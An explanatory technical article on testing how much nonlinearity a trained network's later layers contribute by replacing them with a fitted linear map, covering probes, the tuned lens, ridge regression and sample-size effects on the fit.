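# Replacing the later layers of a neural network with a linear map to measure where it uses nonlinearity

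## What the measurement tests

A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph, through a sequence of layers to produce an output, such as a score for each possible label. Most layers multiply their input by a matrix and then apply a simple nonlinear function to the result. The nonlinear functions let a deep network compute things that no single matrix can, but a trained network may make little use of them at some layers. To test this, researchers can cut the trained network at some depth, replace everything after the cut with a single linear map, and measure how much accuracy drops. If it barely drops, the removed layers contributed little to that task beyond what a matrix could do. Pinson, Boland and colleagues, in *Exploring the development of complexity over depth and time*, proposed partly linear models of this general kind to check the common assumption that every layer transforms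 its input nonlinearly.

### Layers and activation functions

A standard fully connected layer takes a vector $x$ and computes $\phi(Wx + b)$. Training sets the weight matrix $W$ and the constant vector $b$. The activation function $\phi$ acts on each entry separately. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) calls the outputs of a layer its activations and each single output a neuron. A common choice of $\phi$ is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(s) = \max(0, s)$, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero.

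Without $\phi$, extra layers buy nothing. Take two layers and leave the activation function out:

$$h = W_1x + b_1$$
$$y = W_2h + b_2 = (W_2W_1)x + (W_2b_1 + b_2)$$

The product $W_2W_1$ is a matrix and the last bracket is a constant vector, so the two layers are equivalent to one. Repeating this step reduces any number of such layers to one. A stack of these layers can represent fewer maps than one full matrix. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) gives the extreme case of a middle layer with a single neuron, which reduces its input to one number and so rules out most of the matrices that a direct connection could have used.

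(Strictly, a matrix multiplication plus a constant is an affine map. Deep learning researchers mostly call it linear anyway, a convention that Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, state outright, and the linear map in the measurement is linear in this looser sense.)

A linear map cannot compute "exclusive or", for example, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Any linear $f$ satisfies $f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0)$, but for exclusive or the left side is 0 and the right side is 2. Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute it, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ gives the right answer on all four inputs.

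An activation function can also have almost no effect. If a ReLU neuron's input is positive on every example in the data, the neuron outputs it unchanged. Older activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh are curved, but they are nearly linear close to zero, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Multilayer Perceptrons* points out. Finding where a network uses nonlinearity therefore requires a measurement on data, because the architecture only shows where nonlinearity is available.

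### The cut and the score

Number the layers from 1 to $L$ and pick a cut depth $k$. Layers 1 to $k$ form the kept part, $F_k$. All the layers after the cut, up to and including the output, form the suffix, $S_k$. The whole network is then

$$f(x) = S_k(F_k(x)).$$

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, split a network in the same way and observed that the later part trains exactly like a stand-alone network whose inputs happen to be the activations of the earlier part. The measurement takes that view literally. It leaves $F_k$ alone, throws $S_k$ away and puts a matrix $A_k$ and a constant $c_k$ in its place:

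$$\hat f_k(x) = A_kF_k(x) + c_k$$
$$\mathrm{drop}(k) = \mathrm{accuracy}(f) - \mathrm{accuracy}(\hat f_k)$$

Each cut depth $k$ has its own matrix, and plotting the accuracy of $\hat f_k$ against $k$ gives the depth curve. For a language model, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) often replaces accuracy.

With the cut at $k = 0$, no layers are kept, and $\hat f_0$ is an ordinary linear classifier on raw pixels. With the cut at $k = L-1$, the suffix is only the output layer. In most classifiers this layer is already a linear map followed by softmax, which turns scores into probabilities without changing which score is largest, so some linear map can replace it with no drop in accuracy. The measurement tests how far back from the output the cut can move before accuracy starts to fall.

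The matrix $A_k$ can be computed from the suffix's own weights with the activation functions removed, fitted to the suffix's outputs, or trained from scratch on the labels. These methods measure slightly different things. The "L-map" in *Network Dynamics-Based Framework for Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2025) applies the first method to a trained network.

Nonlinearity can also be measured on scales other than accuracy. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) argues that "how nonlinear is this function?" has no single right answer, and that a measure can at best be intuitive and useful. *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021) fits a linear approximator to a component and scores the component by the average cosine similarity between the real and approximated outputs. That score can disagree with the accuracy drop. A linear map may miss much of what the suffix computes and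 still rank the same class first for nearly every image, so that the outputs differ but the drop is close to zero. The drop measures how much nonlinearity the task needed from those layers on those inputs.

### Which components are already linear

Only nonlinear components in the suffix can force a drop in performance, and some components that look complicated are just matrices. A linear map always sends the midpoint of two inputs to the midpoint of their outputs, so a component is nonlinear if even one pair of inputs breaks this rule.

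Convolution, the main operation of image networks, slides a small window of fixed weights across the image and takes a weighted sum at each position. It is linear, so it can be written as a single large matrix with mostly zero entries. Average pooling, which shrinks an image by replacing each window with its mean, is a convolution in which every weight is $1/N$ for a window of $N$ entries, as *Tensor network compressibility of convolutional models* (2024) notes.

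Batch normalisation needs more care, because it behaves differently during training and at inference (when the finished network runs on new inputs). In training it rescales each activation by the mean and variance of the current batch of examples, so the output for one image depends on the others in the batch. At inference Ioffe and Szegedy replace those batch statistics with fixed estimates:

$$y = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x]+\epsilon}}\,x + \left(\beta - \frac{\gamma\,\mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x]+\epsilon}}\right)$$

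By then everything except $x$ is a constant, including the learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ and the small number $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero. Engineers routinely merge the operation into the neighbouring linear layer, which *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) calls "folding".

ReLU fails the midpoint test. It maps the inputs $-1$ and $1$ to 0 and 1, whose mean is 0.5, but it maps their midpoint, 0, to 0. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, multiplies its input $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. It also fails, because it maps the same two inputs to about $-0.16$ and $0.84$, whose mean is 0.34, but maps 0 to 0. Max pooling, which keeps the largest entry in each window, fails too. The windows (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give 1, but their midpoint (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.5. For any one image, max pooling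 acts as a matrix that selects certain entries, and *Instance-wise Linearization of Neural Network for Model Interpretation* (2023) uses this fact. But the selected entries depend on the image, so no single matrix works for all images.

Layer normalisation is nonlinear, though it is easy to confuse with batch normalisation. It subtracts the mean of the entries in a single activation vector and divides by their standard deviation, so the divisor changes with every input. Doubling the vector leaves the output unchanged. A linear map with that property would have to be constant, and layer normalisation is not. Ni and colleagues proved the nonlinearity formally and showed that a network of linear layers and layer normalisations, only three neurons wide, can fit any labelling of $m$ examples if it has on the order of $m$ normalisation layers.

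That leaves softmax attention, which lets a language model move information between positions in a text. At each position, it takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the positions it has access to. The weights come from applying softmax to dot products between other vectors computed from the same input. The average would be linear if the weights were fixed, but they also depend on the input. Leaving constant terms aside, doubling every input vector quadruples the dot products, which shifts the weight towards the largest of them, so the output does not simply double.

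Removing the activation functions makes an image network linear if it is built from convolutions, ReLU, batch normalisation and average pooling. A language model would still be nonlinear, because its attention and layer normalisation would remain.

### Transformer blocks and skip connections

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each as a vector of some length $d$, and sends the vectors through a series of blocks that share one design but have different weights. A final projection turns the result into a score for every possible next token. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, writes block $\ell$ as two steps, with the normalisation left out of the notation:

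$$x'_\ell = x_\ell + \mathrm{MHA}_\ell(x_\ell)$$
$$x_{\ell+1} = x'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x'_\ell)$$

MHA is the attention part. MLP is the feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. It expands the vector to length $4d$, applies an activation function such as GELU, and projects the result back down to length $d$. Balogh (2026) points out in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* that without the activation function, the feed-forward part reduces to $Ax + b$, by the same algebra as before.

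The "$x\,+$" in each line is a skip connection. It carries the input past the computation and adds it back at the end, so each part of a block contributes an update to a running total. Many image networks, including the ResNet family, also have skip connections. A network with skip connections can still work after a block is deleted, because the block's input has the right size and roughly the right form for the next block. With a skip connection, a block can be close to linear either because its updates are tiny or because they are large but well described by a matrix.

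### Three senses of "redundant"

Papers in this area often conclude that some layers are redundant, and the word covers at least three claims.

In one sense, a layer is redundant if you can remove it and pass its input straight to the next layer without much loss in score. *Skip-It?* (2025) uses this sense when it defines a redundant layer as one that acts as an identity function.

A weaker claim is that a layer is linearly replaceable, meaning that its output can be computed by multiplying its input by a matrix and adding a constant. For example, a matrix can exactly replace a layer that rotates every activation vector by 90 degrees, but deleting that layer would badly disrupt the network because every later layer would receive inputs in the wrong coordinates.

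The remaining claim is about how accurately a linear probe can predict the label from a layer's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, defined a probe as a linear classifier, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh_k + b)$, trained to predict the true labels from the activations $h_k$ of one layer while the network stays fixed. A layer adds nothing in this sense if a probe on its output is no more accurate than a probe on its input. The standard has to be probe accuracy rather than information, because each layer receives only the previous layer's output and so can't add information about the label. It can make the information already there easier for a linear classifier to use.

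A layer that acts as the identity is linearly replaceable, because the identity is a linear map. If a layer is exactly linear, so that $h_{k+1} = Ah_k + c$, then any probe on $h_{k+1}$ is also a probe on $h_k$ with different weights, and the layer adds nothing for a probe. Neither converse holds. A rotation is linearly replaceable but is not the identity. A layer that adds nothing for a probe may still not be linearly replaceable, because a probe bypasses the later layers, while a linear replacement has to supply their input, and they may depend on the particular nonlinear form of the original layer's output.

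When the linear map replaces the whole suffix, no later layers receive its output. A map trained on the true labels at cut depth $k$ is therefore the linear probe at layer $k$, and calling the suffix "linearly replaceable" means the same as saying it "adds nothing for a probe". The two claims differ if the map is trained to imitate the suffix's outputs instead.

The vocabulary varies between papers. Garcia uses "replacement" to mean copying one layer's weights into another layer's place, with no linear map involved, and argues that whether two layers count as equivalent depends on the test. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) separates a layer's output from its computation and argues that the output can be partly redundant even when the computation is informative.

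### Why the answer matters

*Every Layer Counts* (Safran, 2026) proves that an extra nonlinear layer can save a ReLU network exponentially many neurons. For every fixed depth $k \geq 2$, there is a function of $d$ inputs that a network of depth $k+1$ can compute with a width of order $d^4$. Any network of depth $k$ needs a width exponential in $d$ even to approximate that function well. But Safran built these functions for the proof, which places the inputs exponentially far from the origin, so the theorem doesn't show whether a network trained on photographs or text benefits nearly as much from its last ten layers. The depth curve provides direct evidence on that question.

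The measurement gives less direct evidence about how the layers divide the computation. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three accounts of what depth does in a language model: layers may build more abstract features from simpler ones, take small steps along a smooth path, or act as an ensemble of similar estimators whose errors partly cancel. A large drop in performance fits the first account well but does not rule out the others, because small steps and averaged estimates can both be nonlinear.

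Replacing a stack of layers with one matrix compresses the network. Balogh counts $8d^2 + 5d$ parameters in the feed-forward part of a block, while a linear map has $d^2 + d$, so at $d = 1024$ the replacement reduces about 8.4 million parameters to about 1.05 million. *Layer Folding* (2021) has the same aim for image networks. It removes activation functions so that neighbouring layers merge and the network runs faster. Deleting layers removes even more parameters, so someone who only wants a smaller model has no reason to fit a matrix where the identity map would suffice.

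The measurement also matters to interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a network arrives at its outputs. If a linear map can replace the suffix, each class score is a weighted sum of the activations at the cut, and the weights show exactly how much each activation contributes. One matrix covers every input, whereas a nonlinear suffix would need a separate linearisation for each. However, the weights explain the suffix only to the extent that the map reproduces its outputs. A map that matches the suffix's accuracy but gets different images wrong is a different classifier built on the same activations.

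## Choosing what replaces the later layers

The accuracy drop depends on which linear map replaces the later layers. Researchers can switch off those layers' activation functions, fit a map to the network's outputs, or train a linear probe on the labels. They can also attach an untrained linear map to the kept layers and train them together.

Switching off the activation functions tests only one linear map. Fitting to the outputs and probing both search all linear maps on the same fixed activations, but with different targets. Retraining also lets the kept layers change. A wider search makes success weaker evidence about the original suffix, because the search may have found a computation the network never performed. It also makes failure stronger evidence, provided the training worked.

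| Replacement | What a small drop shows | What a large drop leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights, activation functions off | Some linear map can do the suffix's job on this task | Whether another linear map would do better |
| Map fitted to the network's outputs | If the outputs also match, the suffix is close to linear on these inputs | Whether a map fitted to another target would keep more accuracy |
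| Linear probe trained on the labels | A linear classifier can get the label from the activations at the cut | Whether another way of training the probe would do better |
| Linear suffix, kept layers retrained | A network with only these nonlinear layers can learn the task | Whether training missed a good solution |

### A worked example

A two-layer network for exclusive or is small enough to check by hand. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, and it computes

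$$h = (\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1))$$
$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mh), \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The output is the first coordinate of $z$, which is $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2)$.

| $x_1, x_2$ | $h$ | $z$ | Network output | Linear map after layer 1 | Layer 2 deleted | Least squares on raw inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
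| 0, 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

If we cut the network after layer 1, the suffix equals the linear map $h_1+h_2$ on every input, because the entries of $h$ are never negative and so the ReLU in layer 2 changes nothing. Fitting a linear map to the network's outputs gives exactly this map and preserves all 4 answers. Switching off the ReLU in layer 2 also gives this map.

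Deleting layer 2 sends $h$ straight to the output, which takes the first coordinate, $h_1$. This coordinate is 1 only for the input (1, 0), so the network now gets (0, 1) wrong and the other three inputs right. Layer 2 is linear on these inputs, but it is still necessary because it adds $h_2$ to the coordinate that the output uses.

If we now cut before layer 1, we fit a least-squares map $ax_1 + bx_2 + c$ to the outputs. The output averages 0.5 whether $x_1$ is 0 or 1, so the best slope $a$ is zero. The same holds for $b$, which leaves the constant 0.5. A constant gives all four inputs the same answer, so it gets 2 of 4 right, which is chance. The least-squares fit overstates the loss a little, because the linear rule "answer 1 if $x_1+x_2$ is above 0.5" gets 3 of 4, failing only on (1, 1). No linear rule gets all four, so the task needs the nonlinearity in layer 1 but not the one in layer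 2.

In this example, the linear map was guaranteed to succeed after layer 1, whatever the suffix computed, because the four inputs produce only three distinct values of $h$. A linear map with two slopes and a constant can match any targets at three points that are not on a line. The same thing happens in a real network when the activations have more dimensions than the sample has examples, so researchers need to score the map on data they did not use for the fit.

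### Switching off the activation functions

For a plain fully connected network without constant terms, this replacement is the product of the weight matrices after the cut:

$$A_k = W_L W_{L-1}\cdots W_{k+1}$$

This product is the L-map of *Network Dynamics-Based Framework for Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, which folds any batch normalisation into the weight matrices before multiplying them. The map needs no fitting, so it can't overfit. If accuracy doesn't drop much when the map replaces the suffix, the researcher has a linear substitute built entirely from the suffix's own weights.

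A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. The L-map is exact if the suffix is linear and an approximation otherwise. In the framework, a fall in accuracy counts as a sign of nonlinearity in the replaced layers, but it may only show that the trained weights make a poor linear map, since they were trained to work with the activation functions in place.

For a single ReLU neuron whose input $s$ follows a standard normal distribution, switching off the ReLU replaces $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ with $s$, which has a mean squared error of 0.5. The best linear fit is roughly $0.5s + 0.4$, with an error of about 0.09. The constant 0.4, which ignores the input, has an error of 0.34, so even it approximates the neuron better than $s$ does. In a deep suffix, errors like this pass through every remaining layer.

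A small change to the exclusive-or network makes the L-map fail outright. Keep layer 1, but let the suffix compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1-h_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2-h_1) = |h_1-h_2|.$$

This still gives the right answer on all four inputs. With the activation functions off, the two terms cancel and the output is always 0, which is right on two of the four inputs. But the linear map $h_1+h_2$ gets all four right, so the suffix is linearly replaceable even though the L-map fails.

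In another experiment in the same framework, a ten-layer ReLU network classified 97.14% of test images correctly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A network of the same shape with no activation functions, trained separately, reached 92.37%. Ten linear layers reduce to one matrix, so some linear map from raw pixels gets at least 92%, and the ReLU network's nonlinear layers add at most about five percentage points of accuracy on this task. If an L-map from the pixels did worse than 92%, the further drop in accuracy would come from the choice of map.

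### Fitting the map to the network's outputs

In *Jump to Conclusions* (2023), Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues used linear regression to fit such maps for language models. They ran 9,000 Wikipedia sentences through a model, recorded the activations at one random position in each, and fitted a matrix that predicts the last layer's vector from an earlier layer's.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) introduces the "tuned lens", which consists of a matrix and a constant vector for each layer. It is trained to match the model's final probability distribution over next tokens, so an error in the activations matters only if it changes the prediction. Fitting the last layer's vector by least squares also penalises errors that the output layer would ignore. Both methods keep the model's own output layer, so they replace all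 the later blocks but not the whole suffix.

Keeping the output layer makes the linear map easier to train. A map directly to next-token scores needs a row for every token in the vocabulary, or 50,000 to 250,000 rows for the models that Belrose and colleagues studied. They found that training a new output matrix for each layer took considerably more steps and often ended with a worse perplexity.

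The natural score for a fitted map is its agreement with the original network. Yom Din and colleagues check whether the model's top token, correct or not, stays the same after the replacement. Agreement is worth reporting alongside accuracy because two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on 20% of their inputs.

Close agreement on fresh data is evidence that the suffix as a whole is nearly linear on inputs of that kind, though the layers inside it may still be individually nonlinear. In the modified exclusive-or network, each of the two ReLUs clips a negative value on one of the inputs, but their sum matches a linear map exactly.

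Poor agreement from a fitted map is better evidence of nonlinearity than a failed L-map, because fitting finds the closest linear map, while the L-map is just the one the weights happen to give. But the fitted map is closest only by the measure used in the fit. On the raw exclusive-or inputs, least squares gives a map that gets two answers right, although another linear map gets three.

### Training a linear probe on the labels

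Alain and Bengio compared their linear probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 16 residual blocks, the probes' error on the 1,000 ImageNet classes fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block to 77% after the eighth and 31% after the last.

Alain and Bengio kept the probes small by first averaging each channel over the whole image. Averaging is linear, so the probes were still linear classifiers, but restricted ones. On raw pixels, a probe gets only the average red, green and blue, which explains much of its 99% error there. A probe on the full activations might have done better at every depth, so these errors may be higher than those from replacing the suffix with the best possible linear map.

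A good probe result also depends on the kept layers and the probe's own training, and may not depend on the suffix at all. Alain and Bengio placed probes in a small convolutional network for MNIST while its weights were still random. Probe error fell from 8% to 2% over the depth of the network, with the largest improvement at the first ReLU. The untrained network's own outputs would have been little better than guesses, so its random suffix was not classifying digits, even though a linear map in its place could.

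Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, found a gap between probe and suffix in trained networks too. They gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images and trained image classifiers until most had memorised the wrong labels. These networks did poorly on new, correctly labelled images. They then built a linear probe that represents each class by the main direction of variation in its activations and predicts the class whose direction gives the largest projection.

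This probe was often more accurate than the network when applied to the last hidden layer. The suffix there is a single matrix, so it is already linear, and the probe is just a better matrix. Replacing the output weights with the probe's directions raised test accuracy in most of the networks without further training, with ResNet-18 the main exception. In the networks that improved, an accuracy drop computed with this probe would have been negative, even though no nonlinearity had been removed.

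A poor result from a linear probe can mislead too, because another linear probe on the same activations may do better. Ketha and Ramaswamy also trained a standard probe by logistic regression on the same corrupted labels. In many layers it did worse than the probe built from class directions, especially when a large share of the labels was wrong. They point out that a poor result from their own linear probe doesn't rule out a better one.

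Even a probe that matches the network on every input may use different information. Suppose the activations at the cut are two numbers, $v = x_1 - x_2$ and $u$, which already equals the exclusive or of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the suffix gives $u$ no weight and computes $|v|$ with two ReLUs. A probe trained on the labels will use $u$ and get all four answers right, as would a map fitted to the network's outputs. Detecting the difference requires an intervention, because changing $u$ alone changes the probe's answer but not the network's.

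Belrose and colleagues ran interventions of this kind on the tuned lens. They found the directions in the activations that most affected the lens's predictions and removed them from the model's activations. Removing these directions tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's own output. This is evidence that the lens and the model use the same features, though not that they combine them in the same way. Belrose and colleagues also argue for training a probe on the model's outputs rather than on true labels, because true labels reward the probe for learning things the model has not learned.

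### Retraining with a linear suffix

If the kept layers stay frozen, training a linear suffix on the labels is the same as probing. Retraining differs from probing only when the kept layers can change, and then they can learn to compute some of what the removed layers computed.

Retraining the layers before the cut tests what a network with fewer nonlinear layers could learn. This is useful for designing a smaller network, but it doesn't show what the trained network computes. For example, suppose the exclusive-or network has an extra first layer that passes $x_1$ and $x_2$ through unchanged, followed by the layer that computes $h$ and the output $h_1+h_2$. If we replace everything after the extra layer with a linear map and keep the extra layer frozen, the map gets at most 3 of the 4 inputs right. If we let the extra layer retrain, it can learn to compute $h$, and a linear map then gets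 all 4 right. Accuracy doesn't drop, even though the removed layers did all the nonlinear computation in the original network.

A failure after retraining is ambiguous for a different reason. In *Nonlinear Advantage*, Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff (2023) made individual channels linear throughout trained image networks, rather than replacing the later layers. They gave each channel's ReLU an adjustable slope for negative inputs, then continued training with a penalty on slopes far from 1, where the function is linear. They then reset the weights and trained the networks again with the same channels linear.

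| 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 | Original accuracy | Made partly linear after training | Same pattern, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| With skip connections | 69.9% | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| Without skip connections | 56.7% | 54.8% | 45.3% |

CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The networks in the last two columns have their nonlinear channels in the same places, so they can represent essentially the same functions, and the gap of nearly ten points between them in the bottom row must come mostly from training. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff found no such gap on CIFAR-10, which is easier and has 10 classes. A retrained network may therefore do badly because training failed to find a good solution that the network could represent.

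If the replacement gets extra training, it should be compared with an original model that got the same training. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, replaced the feed-forward part of GPT-2's second block with a least-squares linear map, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 0.77 from 64.25. After 200 steps of fine-tuning on such text, applied only to the new map, perplexity was 6.92 below that of the original model. GPT-2's training data had not included Wikipedia, so the original model could also improve with this training. When Whipp gave the original feed-forward part the same 200 steps, perplexity fell by 20.70, which makes the fine-tuned linear map almost 14 points worse than the fine-tuned original.

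### Replacing the end and replacing the middle

When a linear map replaces only layers in the middle of a network, its errors feed into the layers after it, which were trained on the exact outputs of the replaced layers. Replacing all the later layers avoids this problem because no layers follow the map.

Whipp's measurements show that how well a linear map fits a layer is a poor predictor of how much using it raises the model's perplexity. In the first block of llama-160m, a small language model, the best linear map explains 96% of the variance in the feed-forward part's output, but replacing that part with the map raises perplexity by 76, from about 41. In GPT-2's first block, the best linear map explains only 79% of the variance, and using it raises perplexity by 2.6. Whipp attributes this to the later layers of some models being very sensitive to small errors in earlier layers.

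Part of the discrepancy may come from the score, since a few output features with very large variance can dominate it. For the median feature in llama-160m's first block, the map explains 68% of the variance. But in GPT-2's second block it explains only 26%, and the replacement raises perplexity by only about one point, so a poor fit to ordinary features can't be the whole explanation. A large increase in perplexity from replacing the middle of a network therefore reflects both the nonlinearity of the replaced part and how sensitive everything after it is to errors.

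The same problem appears in a mild form when a replacement keeps the output layer. The tuned lens extends the logit lens, which drops all the later blocks and passes the activations directly to the output layer. If the dropped blocks' updates are far from zero on average, the output layer receives inputs unlike any it had in training and can produce nonsense. The tuned lens adds a learned constant to make up for the missing average update, and a matrix to correct for differences in how early and late layers represent the same features. A linear map that produces the scores directly avoids this problem because it replaces the output layer too.

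Later layers can sometimes work well with approximate inputs. Yom Din and colleagues alternated between linear maps and working blocks in a 24-layer GPT-2, so that most of the working blocks received approximate activations. Some of these arrangements agreed with the full model more often than a single linear map directly to the last layer did.

Researchers can also let the rest of the network adapt. Balogh replaced the feed-forward parts of 12 middle layers with frozen linear maps, one at a time from the centre outwards. After each replacement, Balogh fine-tuned the layers not yet replaced for 50 steps, with another 200 steps of fine-tuning at the end. This lets the later layers adjust to their new inputs, but it also lets them compensate for whatever the linear maps fail to compute, so a good final score would not show that the 12 original parts were close to linear.

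## Fitting the linear map and scoring it

Least squares gives the linear map that best approximates the suffix exactly, in a single calculation, so the map needs no training. The result still depends on how much data is used to fit it, and the same map can do very well on one score and very badly on another.

### The fit, step by step

The activations at the cut are $h = F_k(x)$, and the suffix's outputs are $y = S_k(h)$, which in a classifier are the class scores before softmax. The first step is to run the network on a set of inputs and record a pair $(h, y)$ for each one. In a language model, every token gives a pair. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) fitted linear replacements for attention layers on 524,288 pairs, taken from 256 text sequences of 2,048 tokens each.

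The second step is to subtract the means $\bar h$ and $\bar y$ and compute two matrices from the centred data: the covariance of the activations with each other, $C_{hh}$, and the covariance of the outputs with the activations, $C_{yh}$. The best linear map is then

$$A_k = C_{yh}C_{hh}^{-1}, \qquad c_k = \bar y - A_k\bar h.$$

The best map's errors have zero covariance with every activation, because if they were correlated with one, changing that activation's weight slightly would reduce the error. This means $C_{yh} - A_kC_{hh} = 0$, and solving for $A_k$ gives the formula.

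The inverse causes trouble if the activations barely vary in some direction. The formula divides by a tiny variance there, so accidents of the sample turn into large weights. Ridge regression prevents this by adding a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights:

$$A_k = C_{yh}(C_{hh} + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

The penalty multiplies the fitted weight along each principal direction of the activations by $v/(v+\lambda)$, where $v$ is the variance in that direction. This barely changes the weights where $v$ is much larger than $\lambda$ and shrinks them to nearly zero where it is much smaller. Balogh used a penalty of 0.01 on sums over 10,000 tokens, which corresponds to $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ in this formula and is so small that it mostly keeps the arithmetic stable.

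The usual way to choose $\lambda$ is to try several values and keep the one with the lowest error on examples left out of the fit. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) describes two shortcuts. One factorisation of the data matrix (its singular value decomposition) is enough for every value of $\lambda$, and the error from leaving out each example in turn needs no refitting. For a single output it is

$$\sum_i \left(\frac{y_i - \hat y_i}{1 - R_{ii}}\right)^2,$$

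where $\hat y_i$ is the prediction from the full fit and $R_{ii}$ is the weight of example $i$'s own output in that prediction. According to *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019), a penalty chosen this way is asymptotically as good as the best possible one.

That works for photographs, but tokens from the same passage resemble each other, so leaving out one token while keeping its neighbours is a weak test. Leaving out whole stretches of text is safer. Whipp held out five contiguous blocks of text in turn when checking the fits for feed-forward parts. The standard deviation of R² between blocks was 0.024 on average and 0.062 at worst.

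The last step is to score the map on inputs that played no part in the fit or in the choice of penalty:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \hat y_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert y_i - \bar y\rVert^2}$$

An R² of 1 means a perfect match. Always predicting the mean output gives 0, and a map that does worse than that has a negative R².

### How many examples the fit needs

Having more examples than dimensions rules out an automatic perfect fit, but a few more aren't enough for a reliable score. Let $d$ be the width of the activations at the cut, $n$ the number of examples and $\sigma^2$ the variance in one output that even the best linear map misses. If the activations are Gaussian and the missed part behaves like independent noise, the expected extra error from estimating the map on a finite sample is

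$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}.$$

*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives a short proof. For fixed activations $H$, the errors in the fitted weights have covariance $\sigma^2(H^\top H)^{-1}$. The average of $(H^\top H)^{-1}$ over Gaussian samples is $C_{hh}^{-1}/(n-d-1)$. Converting weight errors to prediction errors multiplies this by $C_{hh}$, which cancels $C_{hh}^{-1}$ and leaves the identity matrix, whose trace gives the factor $d$.

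Suppose the best linear map has an R² of 0.80. For a wide layer, the formula and its counterpart for the data used in the fit give these expected scores without a penalty:

| Examples per dimension | R² on the data used for the fit | R² on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Fitting the linear map on a small sample makes the later layers look more linear than they are when the map is scored on that sample, and less linear than they are when it is scored on new data. Scoring on held-out data removes the first error but not the second.

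The suffix's output is a fixed function of the activations, so the part the linear map misses isn't random noise. Mourtada (2019) showed in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* that this matters little once $n$ is much larger than $d$. Under some regularity conditions, the worst-case extra error is still about $\sigma^2d/n$ when the target isn't linear, with $\sigma^2$ now a bound on the average squared error at every input. Mourtada also showed that Gaussian inputs are almost the easiest case, since no distribution can bring the worst-case extra error below $\sigma^2d/(n-d+1)$. Other distributions can be much harder. In simulations by Sudjianto and Burakov, the Gaussian formula understated the error at small samples when the inputs had heavy tails, meaning frequent extreme values. Language model activations are known to have extreme values, so the table is probably optimistic for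 them.

Whipp used roughly 12,000 to 24,000 tokens at a width of 768, so by this formula the extra error should be fairly small, about 3% to 7% of the variance the best map misses. Erdogan and colleagues had about 128 tokens per dimension, which brings it below 1%, though tokens from one sequence aren't independent. Balogh used 10,000 tokens for every model, so the extra error is about 11% of the missed variance at a width of 1,024, but about 34% for Pythia-2.8B, which has a width of 2,560. Balogh therefore probably somewhat overestimated how much linear replacement degrades that model.

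This problem is worse for image networks because their early activations have so many dimensions. The first block of ResNet-50 outputs 802,816 numbers per image, and the standard ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million images, or about 1.6 images per dimension. The covariance matrix alone would take up more than two terabytes. These sizes are a practical reason to average each channel over the image before fitting, as Alain and Bengio did for their probes, although averaging can lower the score.

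### Why an exact solution beats gradient training

Solving for the linear map exactly with matrix algebra can fit much better than training it by gradient descent like any other layer. Whipp trained a linear map to replace the feed-forward part of GPT-2's second block. After 3,000 steps it had an R² of about 0.25, while the exact solution scored 0.95 on the same block. Anyone relying on the trained map would have concluded that three quarters of the output variance was nonlinear, when the right figure was about 5%.

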